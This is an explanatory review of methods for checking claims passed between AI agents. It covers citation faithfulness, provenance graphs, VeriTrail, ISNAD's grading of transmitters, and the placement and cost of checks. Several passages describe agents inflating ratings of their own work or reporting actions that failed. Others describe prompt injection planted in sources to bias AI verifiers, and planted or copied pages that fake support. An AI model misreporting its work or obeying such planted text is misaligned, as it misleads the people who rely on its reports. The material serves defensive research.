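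Disagreement between judges still helps decide what a person should review. On the 115 support decisions where the six labelling models disagreed, no model matched the human verdict more than 67% of the time.

The evidence supports using model judges for narrow questions, provided that people measure the judges' errors on claims like those the receiver will see. Ordinary programs should check quotations, numbers and identifiers first, because these programs give the same result every time and their failures are easier to trace.

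### Whether the model used the source it cites

A source can support a claim even if the model did not use that source to write it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced the statement. A model asked for the capital of Germany might answer "Berlin" from memory, then find a document that agrees and cite it. The citation is correct but not faithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

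To test for it, they asked Command R+, a model designed to answer from retrieved documents, to answer questions using five Wikipedia passages. They copied a short phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a passage that the answer had not cited for that phrase, and ran the model again. A model that cites the passages it used should not cite the altered one. Among new answers that repeated the phrase, 12% cited the altered passage when that passage came from a random document. The rate was 57% when the passage was relevant but the first answer had not cited it, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

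In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for the statement that he played the Joker. After the researchers added four words from this answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead.

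Planting the words in relevant passages that the first answer had not cited moved the citation in 9% to 15% of cases on three Wikipedia-based datasets, and in 3% on one based on other web pages. When the words were planted in passages already cited for something else, the model cited the altered passage somewhere in its new answer in 79% to 90% of cases. But it cited the same passages in 100% of cases without the planted words, because the test had selected them for being cited. Wallat and colleagues reported 55% for such passages without a control, so part of that figure may have a similar cause.

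Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model. The training rewarded correct answers but not citing the right passage. None of the agents cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one dataset.

The researchers acknowledge that a model citing the altered passage may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage does contain words from the answer. The test is better evidence that models choose citations partly by matching words than that they ignored the original source.

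Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, asked seven open models to decide legal questions and name the authority behind each decision, then changed the authority while leaving the facts the same. For example, they might ask whether prison staff who read a detainee's medical letters had violated the right to privacy, then ask the same question about the ban on torture. The models named the right authority in 67% to 100% of responses. Changing the authority altered the decision in 30% to 77% of cases about human rights and US Supreme Court opinions, and in 0% to 22% of cases where the model had to identify what a precedent had decided.

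An unchanged decision isn't always a fault, because two laws can lead to the same result. In the precedent task, the researchers changed only the name of the case, and the model could still work out the answer from the surrounding text. Some of the changed decisions were also noise, since rewording the human rights question alone altered 14% to 23% of decisions. Even so, naming the right authority was weak evidence that the decision depended on it.

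For the relapse claim, the writing agent mainly needs to know whether S supports it. A claim can be grounded even if the research agent wrote it from memory, as long as S was available and supports the wording. Faithfulness matters more when someone wants to know where a claim came from, for example if the journal retracts S and they need to find every claim that relied on it. It also affects how well one correct citation predicts that the next will be correct. A model that answers from memory and adds citations afterward may do well on familiar drugs and badly on a new trial.

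The message alone does not show which source the model used, and a record of the fetch shows only that S was available. The research agent's company could test this by running the agent again with a copy of S altered so that relapse among completers fell to 16% instead of 14%. If the agent still reported a 30% reduction, rather than the 20% reduction in the altered copy, it probably did not take the figure from S.

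Correcting a citation can obscure where a claim came from. When a citation doesn't support a claim, Goo and colleagues' system looks for another retrieved passage that does and moves the citation there. The system should keep the original citation and record that it added the replacement later.

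## Tracing and grading a claim that has passed through several agents

The support checks in the previous section compare one claim with one source. Suppose the editing agent has published the headline "Drug D cuts relapse by 30%", based on the writing agent's article, which relied on the research agent's summary of S. Someone who compares the headline with S will find that S does not support it, but not which of the three agents made the mistake. Tracing the claim back through the pipeline helps identify that agent. An editing agent that cannot open S must decide how far to trust a figure that two other agents have already handled, and grading those agents helps it decide.

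### A graph of sources, outputs and claims

A provenance graph records which pieces of information went into which others. In its simplest form, each node is a text (a source, an intermediate output or a final claim), and an arrow, or edge, from one node to another means that the first text was an input to the second. In the example, arrows run from S to the research agent's message, from the message to the article, and from the article to the headline. If the writing agent had combined messages from three research agents, three arrows would lead to the article.

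The standard vocabulary for such graphs is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. It distinguishes entities (such as documents), activities (such as writing a summary) and agents (whoever is responsible for an activity). In the example, a PROV record could show that the research agent carried out a summarizing activity, that this activity used S and generated the message, and that the message derives from S. According to Wang and colleagues, PROV-AGENT extends PROV to AI agents by adding prompts, model responses, decisions and tool interactions. A developer could then look up the prompt that led to the 30% figure.

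PROV can record that the message derives from S, but it has no relation for recording whether S supports the message. Wang and colleagues therefore propose nine relations, which fall into four groups according to how someone could establish them.

| Group | Relations | How to establish them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Use, generate, update | Usually by reading the software's log | The fetch generated a local copy of S |
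| Derivation | Derive | Compare the texts to see whether one is a transformation of the other | The message derives from S |
| Cause | Trigger, depend on | Usually by removing or changing the suspected cause and running the agent again | Without S, the agent would not have written "30%" |
| Support | Support, contradict, invalidate | Read both texts and judge; invalidation also depends on dates and authority | S supports the 30% figure only for patients who completed treatment |

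Wang and colleagues advise a developer who wants an auditable agent to log each step, then spend the rest of the budget on the ability to replay runs and on people who can judge whether claims are supported. Logging every word the model generates would cost more without helping to identify causes or judge support.

A log is also not enough to assign blame. It can show that the research agent sent its message, but not that the headline would have been different without it. AgenTracer, one system in the survey, replays runs with changes and inserted faults to see which agent and step caused a failure.

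The edges in one graph can also differ in reliability. An edge may have been logged by the software at the time, inferred afterward by a model or person, or declared by the agent, as with "(source S)" in the research agent's message. Wang and colleagues consider declared edges the weakest. They recommend reporting accuracy separately for logged and inferred edges, because only logged edges can be checked against the log.

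### Gaps in current tracing systems

Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found three gaps. Few systems keep detailed records and use them for several purposes. Citation checkers mostly deal with retrieved documents and final answers, while security systems that track how untrusted text influences a tool call often don't judge whether the text supports a claim. A developer would have to combine tools from both fields to follow the relapse figure from S through a shared memory to the headline.

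None of the 25 benchmarks in their catalog tests the whole route from evidence through tools, memory and intermediate claims to the final answer. For example, neither of the two memory benchmarks tests whether an agent can trace a stored item to its source. Building a better benchmark is difficult partly because one run can have several defensible graphs. If the research agent had a passage in its input but did not need it, annotators may disagree about whether the message depended on that passage. An exact comparison with one reference graph would penalize reasonable answers.

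The third gap is protection against tampering. The descriptions of the reviewed systems do not report signed or otherwise tamper-evident traces. This matters little when developers debug their own agents, but a receiver at another company has to trust whoever holds the trace. The signed logs and receipts described earlier could fill this gap for actions, but they would not make a support link correct. Protection can also conflict with privacy, because a company that removes confidential documents from a trace may remove what a checker needs.

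The survey covers a selection of the literature. The researchers started from 15 well-known works, followed citations in both directions and rated the systems without an independent second coder. Their findings about missing features therefore apply to the works they reviewed, 17 of which had not been peer reviewed.

### Working back from the final claim

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, describe a method that uses a provenance graph to find where an unsupported claim entered a pipeline. Each node is a text, and each arrow runs from an input to an output. VeriTrail starts at the final output and moves toward the sources:

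1. **Extract the claims.** Claimify, the same researchers' extraction tool, lists the claims in the final output. VeriTrail then follows each claim separately.
2. **Select evidence.** A program splits the direct inputs to the final output into numbered sentences. A language model returns the numbers of the sentences that strongly imply that the claim, or part of it, is true or false. The program discards any number that matches no sentence, so the model cannot invent evidence.
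3. **Give a verdict.** A language model decides whether the evidence fully supports the claim, does not fully support it or is inconclusive. If step 2 found no evidence, the verdict is "not fully supported".
4. **Move back one step.** After a verdict of "fully supported" or "inconclusive", VeriTrail next examines only the inputs to texts that supplied evidence. After "not fully supported", it examines the inputs to every text it has just checked, in case the model overlooked something.
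5. **Repeat or stop.** The process ends when VeriTrail has no earlier texts left to check, or when it reaches a set number of "not fully supported" verdicts in a row.

VeriTrail would check the headline about Drug D against the article first, then the research agent's message, then S. The article supports the headline because it repeats the 30% figure without the restriction. The message also supports it, but S does not. Since the message is the earliest text that supports the headline, VeriTrail would attribute the error to the step that produced the message.

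VeriTrail checks every text against the wording of the final claim, which helps with the gradual drift described earlier. If the headline had been "Drug D prevents relapse" but, according to the article, the drug prevented only a third of relapses, VeriTrail would find that the article does not support the headline. If no earlier text supported it either, VeriTrail would place the error in the last step.

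Microsoft's blog post *VeriTrail* gives an example of an error in the last step. An AI-written answer based on news articles claimed that problems repairing electric vehicle batteries contribute to slow car sales in China. One intermediate text said that such problems "may also contribute" to slow sales, but didn't mention China. An earlier text said that they influence China's electric vehicle market, but didn't mention slow sales. Because neither text supported the full claim, VeriTrail stopped there and attributed the error to the final answer, which seems to have combined the two statements and dropped the word "may".

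For a supported claim, VeriTrail returns the selected sentences from each step. In Microsoft's other example, an answer included the claim that US legislators had tried to address the cost of diabetes supplies. VeriTrail traced this claim through three intermediate texts to a quotation about a North Carolina bill to cap the price of insulin. Someone who doubts the claim can read four sentences instead of every text in the pipeline.

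### VeriTrail's accuracy and cost

Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on two kinds of pipeline. In the first, a model summarized parts of 22 novels, then summarized the summaries until one remained for each novel. The final summaries contained 734 claims. In the second, GraphRAG answered 20 questions about 1,479 news articles. This system extracts people, places and other items from the articles, writes reports on groups of related items, and combines the reports into an answer. The answers contained 560 claims.

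People labelled the claims as supported or unsupported. The news claims were hard to judge. Agreement among the five annotators was 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 for claims that no annotator reported being unsure about.

The table compares VeriTrail with three simpler methods. One retrieves the 15 passages most similar to the claim and asks GPT-4o for a verdict. The other two give a model the whole source, or as much of it as fits. F1 here is the average of the scores for recognizing supported and unsupported claims. The "limit" is the number of consecutive failures after which VeriTrail stops.

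| Method | F1, novels | F1, news | Unsupported claims caught, novels | Unsupported claims caught, news | Cost per claim, novels | Cost per claim, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail with GPT-4o, limit 1 | 0.740 | 0.766 | 86.5% | 89.8% | $0.90 | $1.22 |
| VeriTrail with GPT-4o, limit 3 | 0.845 | 0.795 | 70.8% | 55.9% | $1.20 | $2.12 |
| Retrieval with GPT-4o | 0.696 | 0.751 | 69.8% | 57.5% | $0.12 | $0.04 |
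| Gemini 1.5 Pro, whole source | 0.611 | 0.498 | 31.2% | 70.1% | $0.38 | $3.37 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, whole source | 0.607 | 0.629 | 17.7% | 29.1% | $0.06 | $0.54 |

With a limit of 3, VeriTrail had the highest F1, and 76% of its flags on the novels and 85% on the news were correct. With a limit of 1, only 44% and 55% were correct, but it caught many more unsupported claims. On the news data, VeriTrail with a limit of 3 cost about 50 times as much as simple retrieval and caught no more unsupported claims, although it raised fewer false alarms.

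A cheaper model reduces the cost considerably. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1, VeriTrail cost $0.09 per claim for the novels and $0.14 for the news, compared with $1.65 and $2.41 for human annotation. Metropolitansky and Larson report that VeriTrail still outperformed the simpler methods with this setup. All the models in the comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at judging a claim against a long source in one pass.

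The accuracy gains came largely from careful selection of evidence. In a smaller test, the researchers kept the backward tracing but selected evidence by similarity, as in the retrieval method. With 15 passages, this version had a lower F1 than plain retrieval on the novels (0.615 against 0.666) and a higher F1 on the news (0.777 against 0.722). The complete VeriTrail had the highest F1 on both (0.692 and 0.812).

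The main reason to trace a claim is therefore to find where an error began. The scores in the table do not measure how well VeriTrail does this, because the human labels record only whether the final claim had support, not which step introduced the error.

VeriTrail also needs the whole graph, which is manageable for a company that runs the entire pipeline, even a large one. Microsoft reports that the graphs in one dataset averaged 114,368 nodes. With a limit of 3, VeriTrail checked only 47% of the nodes for the novels and 1% for the news. But if the research agent belongs to another company, the writing agent may have only the message and its citation, and would need that company's intermediate texts to trace the claim further. Microsoft uses VeriTrail only for research and does not sell it.

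### Grading the agents that handled a claim

VeriTrail treats the source documents as correct and keeps no record of which agents made mistakes in earlier runs. Raja proposes a framework, ISNAD, that does keep such a record. The name comes from the study of hadith, reports about the Prophet Muhammad that passed through chains of narrators. Scholars recorded the chain behind each report and graded the narrators for accuracy and integrity.

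In ISNAD, a transmitter is anything that originates, changes or passes on a claim, such as a source, a text-extraction program, a particular version of a model, or a person. Each claim carries the full list of its transmitters. If a step is missing from the list, the chain counts as weak, however good the other transmitters are.

Each transmitter has a separate grade (reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected) for each subject area. The research agent might be reliable on drug dosages and weak on trial statistics. Grades change with test results, audits, contradictions, confirmations and human reviews. A new version of a model starts without a grade. This rule fails if a provider changes a hosted model without changing its version number, so Raja recommends regular retesting.

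Raja also distinguishes a transmitter that makes honest mistakes from one that somebody can manipulate, for example with instructions planted in a web page. A transmitter could have a low error rate in ordinary tests and still be open to manipulation.

The grades should come from outside evidence because agents can easily inflate ratings of their own work. Raja cites a 2026 paper by Prakash that describes a "Provenance Paradox": when agents can exaggerate their own quality, a system that assigns tasks by stated quality can do worse than one that assigns them at random. Suppose three agents are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, and the worst one claims 99% while the others report honestly. A system that assigns tasks by these ratings always chooses the worst agent and gets 60% of its tasks right. Choosing at random would get about 77% right.

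A chain receives the grade of its weakest transmitter, so an excellent editing agent cannot raise the grade of a figure that came through a weak research agent. Raja allows one exception, because a language model can sometimes repair an earlier error. A model that does so may raise the chain's grade, but no higher than its own, and only if independent evidence supports the repair.

The weakest-link rule is simple to apply, but it ignores how errors accumulate. If four transmitters each preserve 95% of claims and their errors are independent, a claim has about an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of passing through all four intact. The rule gives this chain the same grade as a chain with one such transmitter. Raja acknowledges a special case, where a claim passes through the same transmitter twice, but the published software does not yet penalize it.

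ISNAD judges the content of a claim separately by comparing it with what the knowledge base already contains. The claim may be consistent with the existing content, contradict it, or be unverifiable, which means that the checker cannot decide. The chain's grade and this verdict together determine what happens to the claim:

| Chain | Consistent | Contradictory | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, all transmitters reliable | Serve | Send to a person for review | Serve with a caveat |
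| Complete, but at least one transmitter is ungraded or only acceptable | Serve with a caveat and look for a second chain | Hold for review | Hold for review |
| Incomplete, or with a weak transmitter | Hold until another chain supports the claim | Quarantine | Hold for review |
| Contains a rejected transmitter | Reject the claim and quarantine the transmitter | Reject the claim and quarantine the transmitter | Reject the claim and quarantine the transmitter |

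Suppose the chain behind the relapse claim is complete and the research agent is rated "acceptable" on clinical trials. If the knowledge base already contains the 10% figure for all patients, the content check should find a contradiction. If it contains nothing about Drug D, the claim is unverifiable. In both cases, the claim goes to the review queue according to the table.

The first row shows why the content check must be separate. If every transmitter were graded "reliable" and the knowledge base contained nothing about Drug D, ISNAD would serve the unrestricted 30% claim with a caveat. The grades reflect past performance, so they could not reveal that a restriction was omitted from this claim.

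### ISNAD's test on textbook claims

Raja tested the framework on 20,000 claims extracted from physics textbooks. A program assigned each claim a text-extraction tool and a model that processed the text, then corrupted some claims at rates that depended on these transmitters. It might swap two digits, remove a "not" or replace a unit. About 5% of the chains also had a missing step. Raja used 30% of the claims to grade the transmitters and the other 14,001 to test the results.

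| Transmitter | Share of claims it corrupted | Grade it received |
|---|---|---|
| Current extraction tool | 1% | Reliable in every subject |
| Better processing model | 2% | Acceptable in every subject |
| Worse processing model | 15% | Rejected in 49 of 50 cases, weak in one |
| Old extraction tool | 18% | None |

(The 50 cases are five subjects in each of ten runs.)

ISNAD quarantined 4,057 claims, 29% of the test set, because their chains contained a rejected transmitter. This confirms that the software applied the weakest-link rule, but not that the claims were wrong. Even if all of them had come through the old extraction tool, the stated rates imply that about 70% (0.85 × 0.82) would have been intact. Quarantine at this level would remove more good claims than bad ones, which may be acceptable when an error could harm someone but is wasteful otherwise.

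The worst transmitter received no grade. Raja explains that the old extraction tool handled too few of the claims set aside for grading. Grading each subject separately makes a missing grade more likely, because the evidence about a transmitter is spread over several grades. Raja recommends that operators monitor how much evidence supports each grade and treat a persistent shortage as a risk.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Raja writes that the program chose the tools and models at random with equal probability, and that the old tool was among the largest sources of errors. If the test used only the two extraction tools listed, the old one should have handled about half of the claims. The worse processing model should also have handled about half, yet rejecting it led to only 29% of claims being quarantined. The program may have used other transmitters or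 assigned them unequally.

The test also could not show whether ISNAD is better than a simpler system that serves the claims with the highest confidence scores. Raja planned to compare the two systems when they served the same share of claims, but the smallest share in the comparison was 20% and ISNAD served only 4.8%. None of the claims ISNAD served had been corrupted, compared with 15.1% of those the simpler system served at the 20% level. Raja does not present this as an advantage, because a system that serves very few claims can easily have a low error rate. The confidence scores were also artificial and contained no useful information about which claims were corrupt, so the simpler system would have been a weak baseline even if both had served the same share.

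In another part of the paper, Raja varied how much bad evidence it took to lower a transmitter's grade, and ISNAD served more claims, between 7.1% and 10.0%. It graded at most two of the four transmitters correctly in these runs, compared with three in the main test, and none with the most lenient settings. The paper doesn't explain why ISNAD served more claims or why it graded fewer transmitters correctly. Its statement that ISNAD could not exceed 4.8% therefore holds only for the settings used in that comparison, but even 10% is too low for most uses.

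Raja attributes the low coverage mainly to the content checker, which compares words instead of meanings and returned "unverifiable" for most real sentences. The table of actions then sends most claims to a review queue that is too small for them. A language model could judge many more claims, but it would have the error rates described in the previous section, and nobody has yet tested ISNAD with one.

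### When two sources count as two

ISNAD lets a claim gain standing if a second, independent chain supports it. The arithmetic shows how much depends on the word "independent". The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that each of two sources is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong

0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time.

Now suppose that half the time both sources copy one origin, which is also wrong 10% of the time, and that otherwise they are independent. Both are then wrong

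0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5% of the time.

A receiver usually wants to know how likely a claim is to be wrong when the sources agree. For a yes-or-no question, that chance is 1.2% if the sources are independent and 6.0% with the copying, compared with 10% for one source alone. Adding more sources that copy in the same way hardly helps. With ten, all would still be wrong about 5% of the time, because half the time they all repeat one origin.

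A provenance record lets the receiver tell the two situations apart. If the record shows a common origin, the receiver should treat the sources as one, with a 10% chance of error. If it shows separate origins, their agreement reduces the chance of error to 1.2%. The three copies of the relapse figure described earlier would therefore count as one source.

Raja's software treats two chains as independent if they share no transmitter, model family or original source. It caps the effect of corroboration and requires at least one supporting chain to reach a minimum grade on its own, so a group of weak chains cannot combine into a strong one. Hadith scholars similarly saw a shared narrator as a reason to doubt that apparently separate chains were independent.

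Raja tested the rule on matching sentences from English and Simple English Wikipedia, and from two physics textbooks by different authors. The software raised the grade in all 603 Wikipedia cases and all 104 textbook cases. It also correctly left the grade unchanged in eight Wikipedia tests that violated one of the rule's conditions, such as two chains that used the same family of models. Raja ran no such tests on the textbooks.

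These results show that the mechanism works, but not that the upgrades were justified. In a manual check of a small sample, only 65% of the Wikipedia pairs clearly stated the same fact, so some claims were probably upgraded because of a sentence about something else. Many Simple English articles are simplified versions of the English ones, which makes them poor examples of independent sources. Raja also notes that two apparently independent sources may repeat the same widespread mistake, which the software cannot detect.

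### Contrary evidence that nobody cited

Checking a claim's cited source does not reveal contrary evidence elsewhere. How a receiver could find that evidence depends on whether any agent in the pipeline retrieved it.

Suppose the research agent opened a second trial of Drug D, which found no effect, and cited only S. The message doesn't mention the second trial, but a log of the agent's searches would include it. Wang and colleagues distinguish the evidence available to an agent from the evidence it used. They mention PaperTrail, an interface for scholarly questions that marks omitted evidence as well as supported and unsupported claims. A receiver with access to the log could similarly compare each claim with everything the agent retrieved on the subject.

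VeriTrail can miss this kind of omission. Suppose a second research agent read the trial that found no effect but told the writing agent only that "research on Drug D continues". VeriTrail would not select that sentence as evidence, because it neither supports nor contradicts the headline. It would select the first research agent's message, which supports the headline, and then examine only that message's inputs, so it would never check the trial that found no effect. Checking every input would avoid the problem but take much more computation.

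If no agent retrieved the evidence against a claim, the pipeline's records will not contain it. The receiver then has to run its own search or compare the claim with a collection of documents that the sender did not choose. ISNAD's content check makes this kind of comparison. In an early trial of the idea, Raja had a language model read several physics textbooks into a knowledge base and report contradictions. It found 19, all confirmed by manual review. The number it missed is unknown because nobody has a complete list of the contradictions in those books.

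None of the 19 was an error in a textbook. For example, one book gave momentum as mass times velocity, and another gave a photon's momentum as Planck's constant divided by wavelength. Both formulas are right for the cases they describe, so the remedy was to state where each applies. The conflict between 30% and 10% is similar because each figure is right for a different group of patients.

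## Where the check runs, what it costs and how it can be deceived

The checks described so far could run in four places. The research agent could check the Drug D message before sending it, a gateway could check it while carrying it between agents, the writing agent could check it on arrival, or the check could run on the finished article. The location determines whom the receiver has to trust and how far an error travels before anyone notices it.

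| Place | Whom the receiver must trust | Errors it can stop in time | Repeated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending agent | The sender's company | Errors in the message, before anyone else reads them | Receivers that distrust the sender check again |
| Gateway | The gateway's operator | Errors in messages that pass through the gateway | Little, if receivers accept the gateway's verdict |
| Receiver | Itself for document claims, the record keeper for action claims | Errors on which this receiver would have acted | Every receiver of the same claim checks it |
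| End of the pipeline | Whoever runs the final check | Errors in the final text, but not actions that agents took earlier | Least, because only claims in the final text need a check |

The research agent's software has the best evidence for checking a claim, since it still holds S and the record of the fetch. But the model that wrote a claim often checks it too and may repeat its mistake. *VReAct* (2026), a design for agents with built-in checks, puts the checker outside the model's loop, and a controller stops the agent from continuing past a rejection. This protects the research agent's company, but the writing agent's company still has to trust the sender's statement that the check took place.

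*Epistemic Guard*, the receipt system that runs outside the agent's process, can serve as a gateway. After each reply, a small model looks for statements that an action succeeded. A program then searches for a signed receipt of a successful call of that kind. If the statement names a file or address, the call must have involved it too. In a test on 60 replies, with some tool calls deliberately made to fail, the system caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 honest replies, seven of which reported that something had failed. An agent that can reach its tools without going through the gateway escapes the check.

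Ghosh notes that the A2A gateway in PCM's reference implementation forwards messages without verifying them. Ghosh recommends that the receiver's software verify each message before the receiving model sees it, remove rejected messages, and mark each remaining claim as proven or as resting on the sender's word. Models tend to treat what they read as a premise, so a later warning may not help.

### Checking early or late

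*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) compared early and late checks in a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. The first agent extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a narrative, and the fourth reviewed it. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures in the first agent's output and ran the chain under three conditions.

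| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports without altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Internal consistency (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

This comparison is unfair to the final check, which could detect errors but not correct them, so it could not reduce the number that survived. A real publisher could withhold a report that failed the check. The checks also compared figures with known correct values, which a gateway would not normally have.

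Another of their experiments gives better evidence that errors become harder to spot. GPT-4o, without access to the correct values, flagged 72.0% of the altered figures in the first agent's output but only 50.9% in the last agent's. A checker can easily compare a false cost of $71.2 billion with a company filing, but once the second agent has turned it into "an 8.3% increase", the checker has to reconstruct the calculation. Part of the decline may be less harmful, because later agents sometimes drop a figure altogether.

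The check after the first agent caught 75.4% of the altered figures, and all three checks together caught 76.9%, so the later checks caught few errors that the first had missed. But every error was already present at the first check, so the experiment could not show how well a later check catches an error that the third agent introduces.

It therefore makes sense to check each document claim against its source at the first handoff and attach a signed verdict. Software at later handoffs would only need to confirm that the wording had not changed, and any new or reworded claim would get its own check against the source. Later receivers would have to trust whoever signed the verdict. A final check before publication is still worthwhile because the last agents can also introduce errors.

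### What to do with a verdict

A receiver can act on a proven claim, pass on an unproven one labelled as the sender's word, and refuse a failed one. How much it should demand depends on the harm an error would do. Acting on an unproven claim makes sense only if

chance of error × harm from the error < cost of obtaining proof or doing without the claim.

Suppose 5% of the research agent's unproven claims are wrong. If a wrong fetch date costs $2 to correct, the expected loss from accepting an unproven date is 10 cents, so proof is hardly worth seeking. If publishing without permission costs $10,000, the expected loss is $500, far more than it costs to ask Dr Lee.

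*Epistemic Guard* applies a similar idea to claims from web pages. It sorts them into three hazard levels and requires more evidence for an irreversible action than for a casual mention. The writing agent could handle the Drug D message as follows.

The claim "I fetched S today" matters little to the article, because the writing agent can download S itself. If no attested record supports the claim, the writing agent can pass it on as "the research agent reports that it fetched S on 5 October 2026".

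The claim "Dr Lee approved publication" must be proven before the article appears, and the approval must cover the final text. Without proof, the writing agent can keep drafting while someone asks Dr Lee. Labelling the claim "unverified" would not be enough, since several of the monitors in Hu's experiments approved risky requests with that label. The publishing program itself should not run without a proven approval.

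The relapse claim should fail if the checker reads all of S, because S gives a 10% reduction for all patients. A checker that reads only the sentence about patients who completed treatment might return "unproven". Either way, the writing agent should not print the unrestricted 30% figure. It can send the claim back with both figures from S and ask for a corrected version.

In 87 of the 266 cases where Singh and Pawar's checks intervened, the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent did not use the annotated correction, which left a gap in the report. These gaps help explain the lower consistency scores in the table. The scoring model did not have the correct values, so it did not reward reports for accuracy.

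### Time, money and data

Checks on signed records are fast. In Ghosh's tests, a message with one claim and its evidence was 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, and verifying a message took about a millisecond. The sender also waits about a second for the signer to issue a log root that covers the new records. The evidence goes to the checking program, so it takes up no space in the model's input.

Rules that compare claims with structured data can be even faster. *VERITYGATE* (2026), which checks a model's explanations against such data, reports a median of 9 microseconds for 14 claims.

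Judging whether prose supports a claim usually takes at least one call to a language model. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports the calls and time needed by VeriScore, one of the claim extractors compared earlier, which also checks the claims it extracts. For an average response of 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore made 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 web searches and 23 model calls to judge them. These 60 calls took about 100 seconds. The researchers trained a model to extract and judge all the claims in one pass, which made the whole process 6.6 times faster. The model gave 66% of VeriScore's claims the same verdict, gave 18% a different one and missed 15%.

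Two other papers give costs for checks that use language models. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes a multi-step check named ProvenanceGuard, which is unrelated to the system of the same name described earlier. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested whether models could tell if references to scientific papers were correct.

| Check | What one check covers | Typical delay | Other cost |
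|---|---|---|---|
| Signed records (Ghosh) | One message | About 1 ms | 4.2 to 6.1 KB with one claim |
| Receipts and a small model (*Epistemic Guard*) | One reply | 9 to 18 ms | No graphics processor needed |
| One model call (Kim and colleagues) | One reference | 1 to 10 s for most models | One call |
| Several model calls (*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*) | One case | 2.9 or 7.5 s, depending on the model | 3.6 calls and $0.011 on average |
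| VeriScore (Rajendhran and colleagues) | 23 claims | About 100 s | About 60 calls and searches |
| Single-pass model (Rajendhran and colleagues) | 23 claims | About 15 s | One model call, plus searches |

(The 15 seconds follow from the reported speedup.)

Checking a claim can be cheap if the evidence is already at hand. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) reports spending $149.82 on 27,751 checks of medical claims, or about half a cent each. At that price, checking 20 claims costs about 11 cents once, or about 43 cents in total if they are checked at each of four handoffs. The delay may matter more than the money when a user is waiting, since a few seconds at every handoff add up.

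Running the fast checks first saves time and money, because a model then has to judge only the claims that they cannot settle.

### What honest senders lose

Any check strict enough to be useful will refuse some honest messages. Of the 83 honest messages in Ghosh's benchmark, PCM accepted 69, accepted 12 as unproven and rejected 2. The 12 cited a real approval but did not have the checker confirm that it covered the request. PCM shows the sender how to correct this, so an honest sender can try again. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, PCM marked them all as unproven and rejected none, so a sender whose records are temporarily unavailable does not appear dishonest.

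Error rates are higher when models check references. In the study by Kim and colleagues, twelve language models without tools wrongly flagged between 5% and 70% of valid references. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged the fewest but caught only 48% of the false references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% and wrongly flagged 16% of the valid ones. With access to databases, GPT-5.1 caught 97% of the false references, up from 84%, but it also wrongly flagged 48% of the valid ones, up from 41%, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing.

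Attaching evidence also reduces the sender's privacy. According to Ghosh, a PCM receiver learns the sender's identity, the request and the names of the people who approved it. Each attached record also reveals details such as the time, the tool, the policy decision and any servers the agent contacted. The sender can leave out records and hide the arguments of calls, but it cannot take back an argument it has revealed, and the signature proves where the information came from.

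To prove that it fetched S, the research agent might disclose the full address, which could include search terms that reveal what its company is working on. To prove the approval, it has to name Dr Lee. Ghosh recommends disclosing only what each claim needs, but this makes it harder for the receiver to see whether the sender left out an unfavourable record.

### Sources that mislead the checker

A language model that checks whether a source supports a claim has to read the source, which may contain instructions aimed at the model (prompt injection). For example, a web page could include an instruction for AI reviewers to approve every claim that cites it. Biasing the verifier was the most damaging attack in Jamshidi's experiment, but Jamshidi set the bias directly, so the result does not show how often planted text would succeed.

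Ordinary programs that compare hashes, numbers or receipts do not follow instructions planted in a source, which is another reason to run them first. Limiting a model judge to a few fixed verdicts prevents it from passing such instructions to the next agent, but the judge can still return the wrong verdict.

An attacker can also publish a false source for agents to cite. If a planted page states that Drug D cut relapse by 30% among all patients, a support checker will correctly find that the page supports the claim. The attacker also spends less than the checker. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written misinformation, estimates that articles from two inexpensive models cost about 0.1 cents each to generate and more than 20 cents each to check. Across all the models tested, web searches accounted for about two-thirds of the checking cost.

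An attacker can copy a page to several websites to make it look as if independent sources agree. *Epistemic Guard* compares short sequences of words and counts near-identical pages as one source. In its tests, it recognized all copies with up to about 15% of the wording changed. It recognized 40% of the sets of copies when about 30% was changed, and none when about 45% was changed. The method therefore works against reprints but not against an attacker who has a language model rewrite each copy.

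An agent's output can return as a source even without an attacker. A later agent may cite a shared memory entry that supports a claim word for word only because another agent wrote the claim there, as with the relapse figure earlier.

*Epistemic Guard* tries to prevent this by requiring a signature for each entry and providing no way to sign a model's own prose or untrusted text from tools. It accepted 200 authorized entries and blocked 100 unauthorized ones, 50 containing model prose and 50 with forged keys. These tests confirm that the rule works as designed, but they do not cover a trusted tool that returns text an agent wrote earlier.

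### Limiting poisoned memory by provenance

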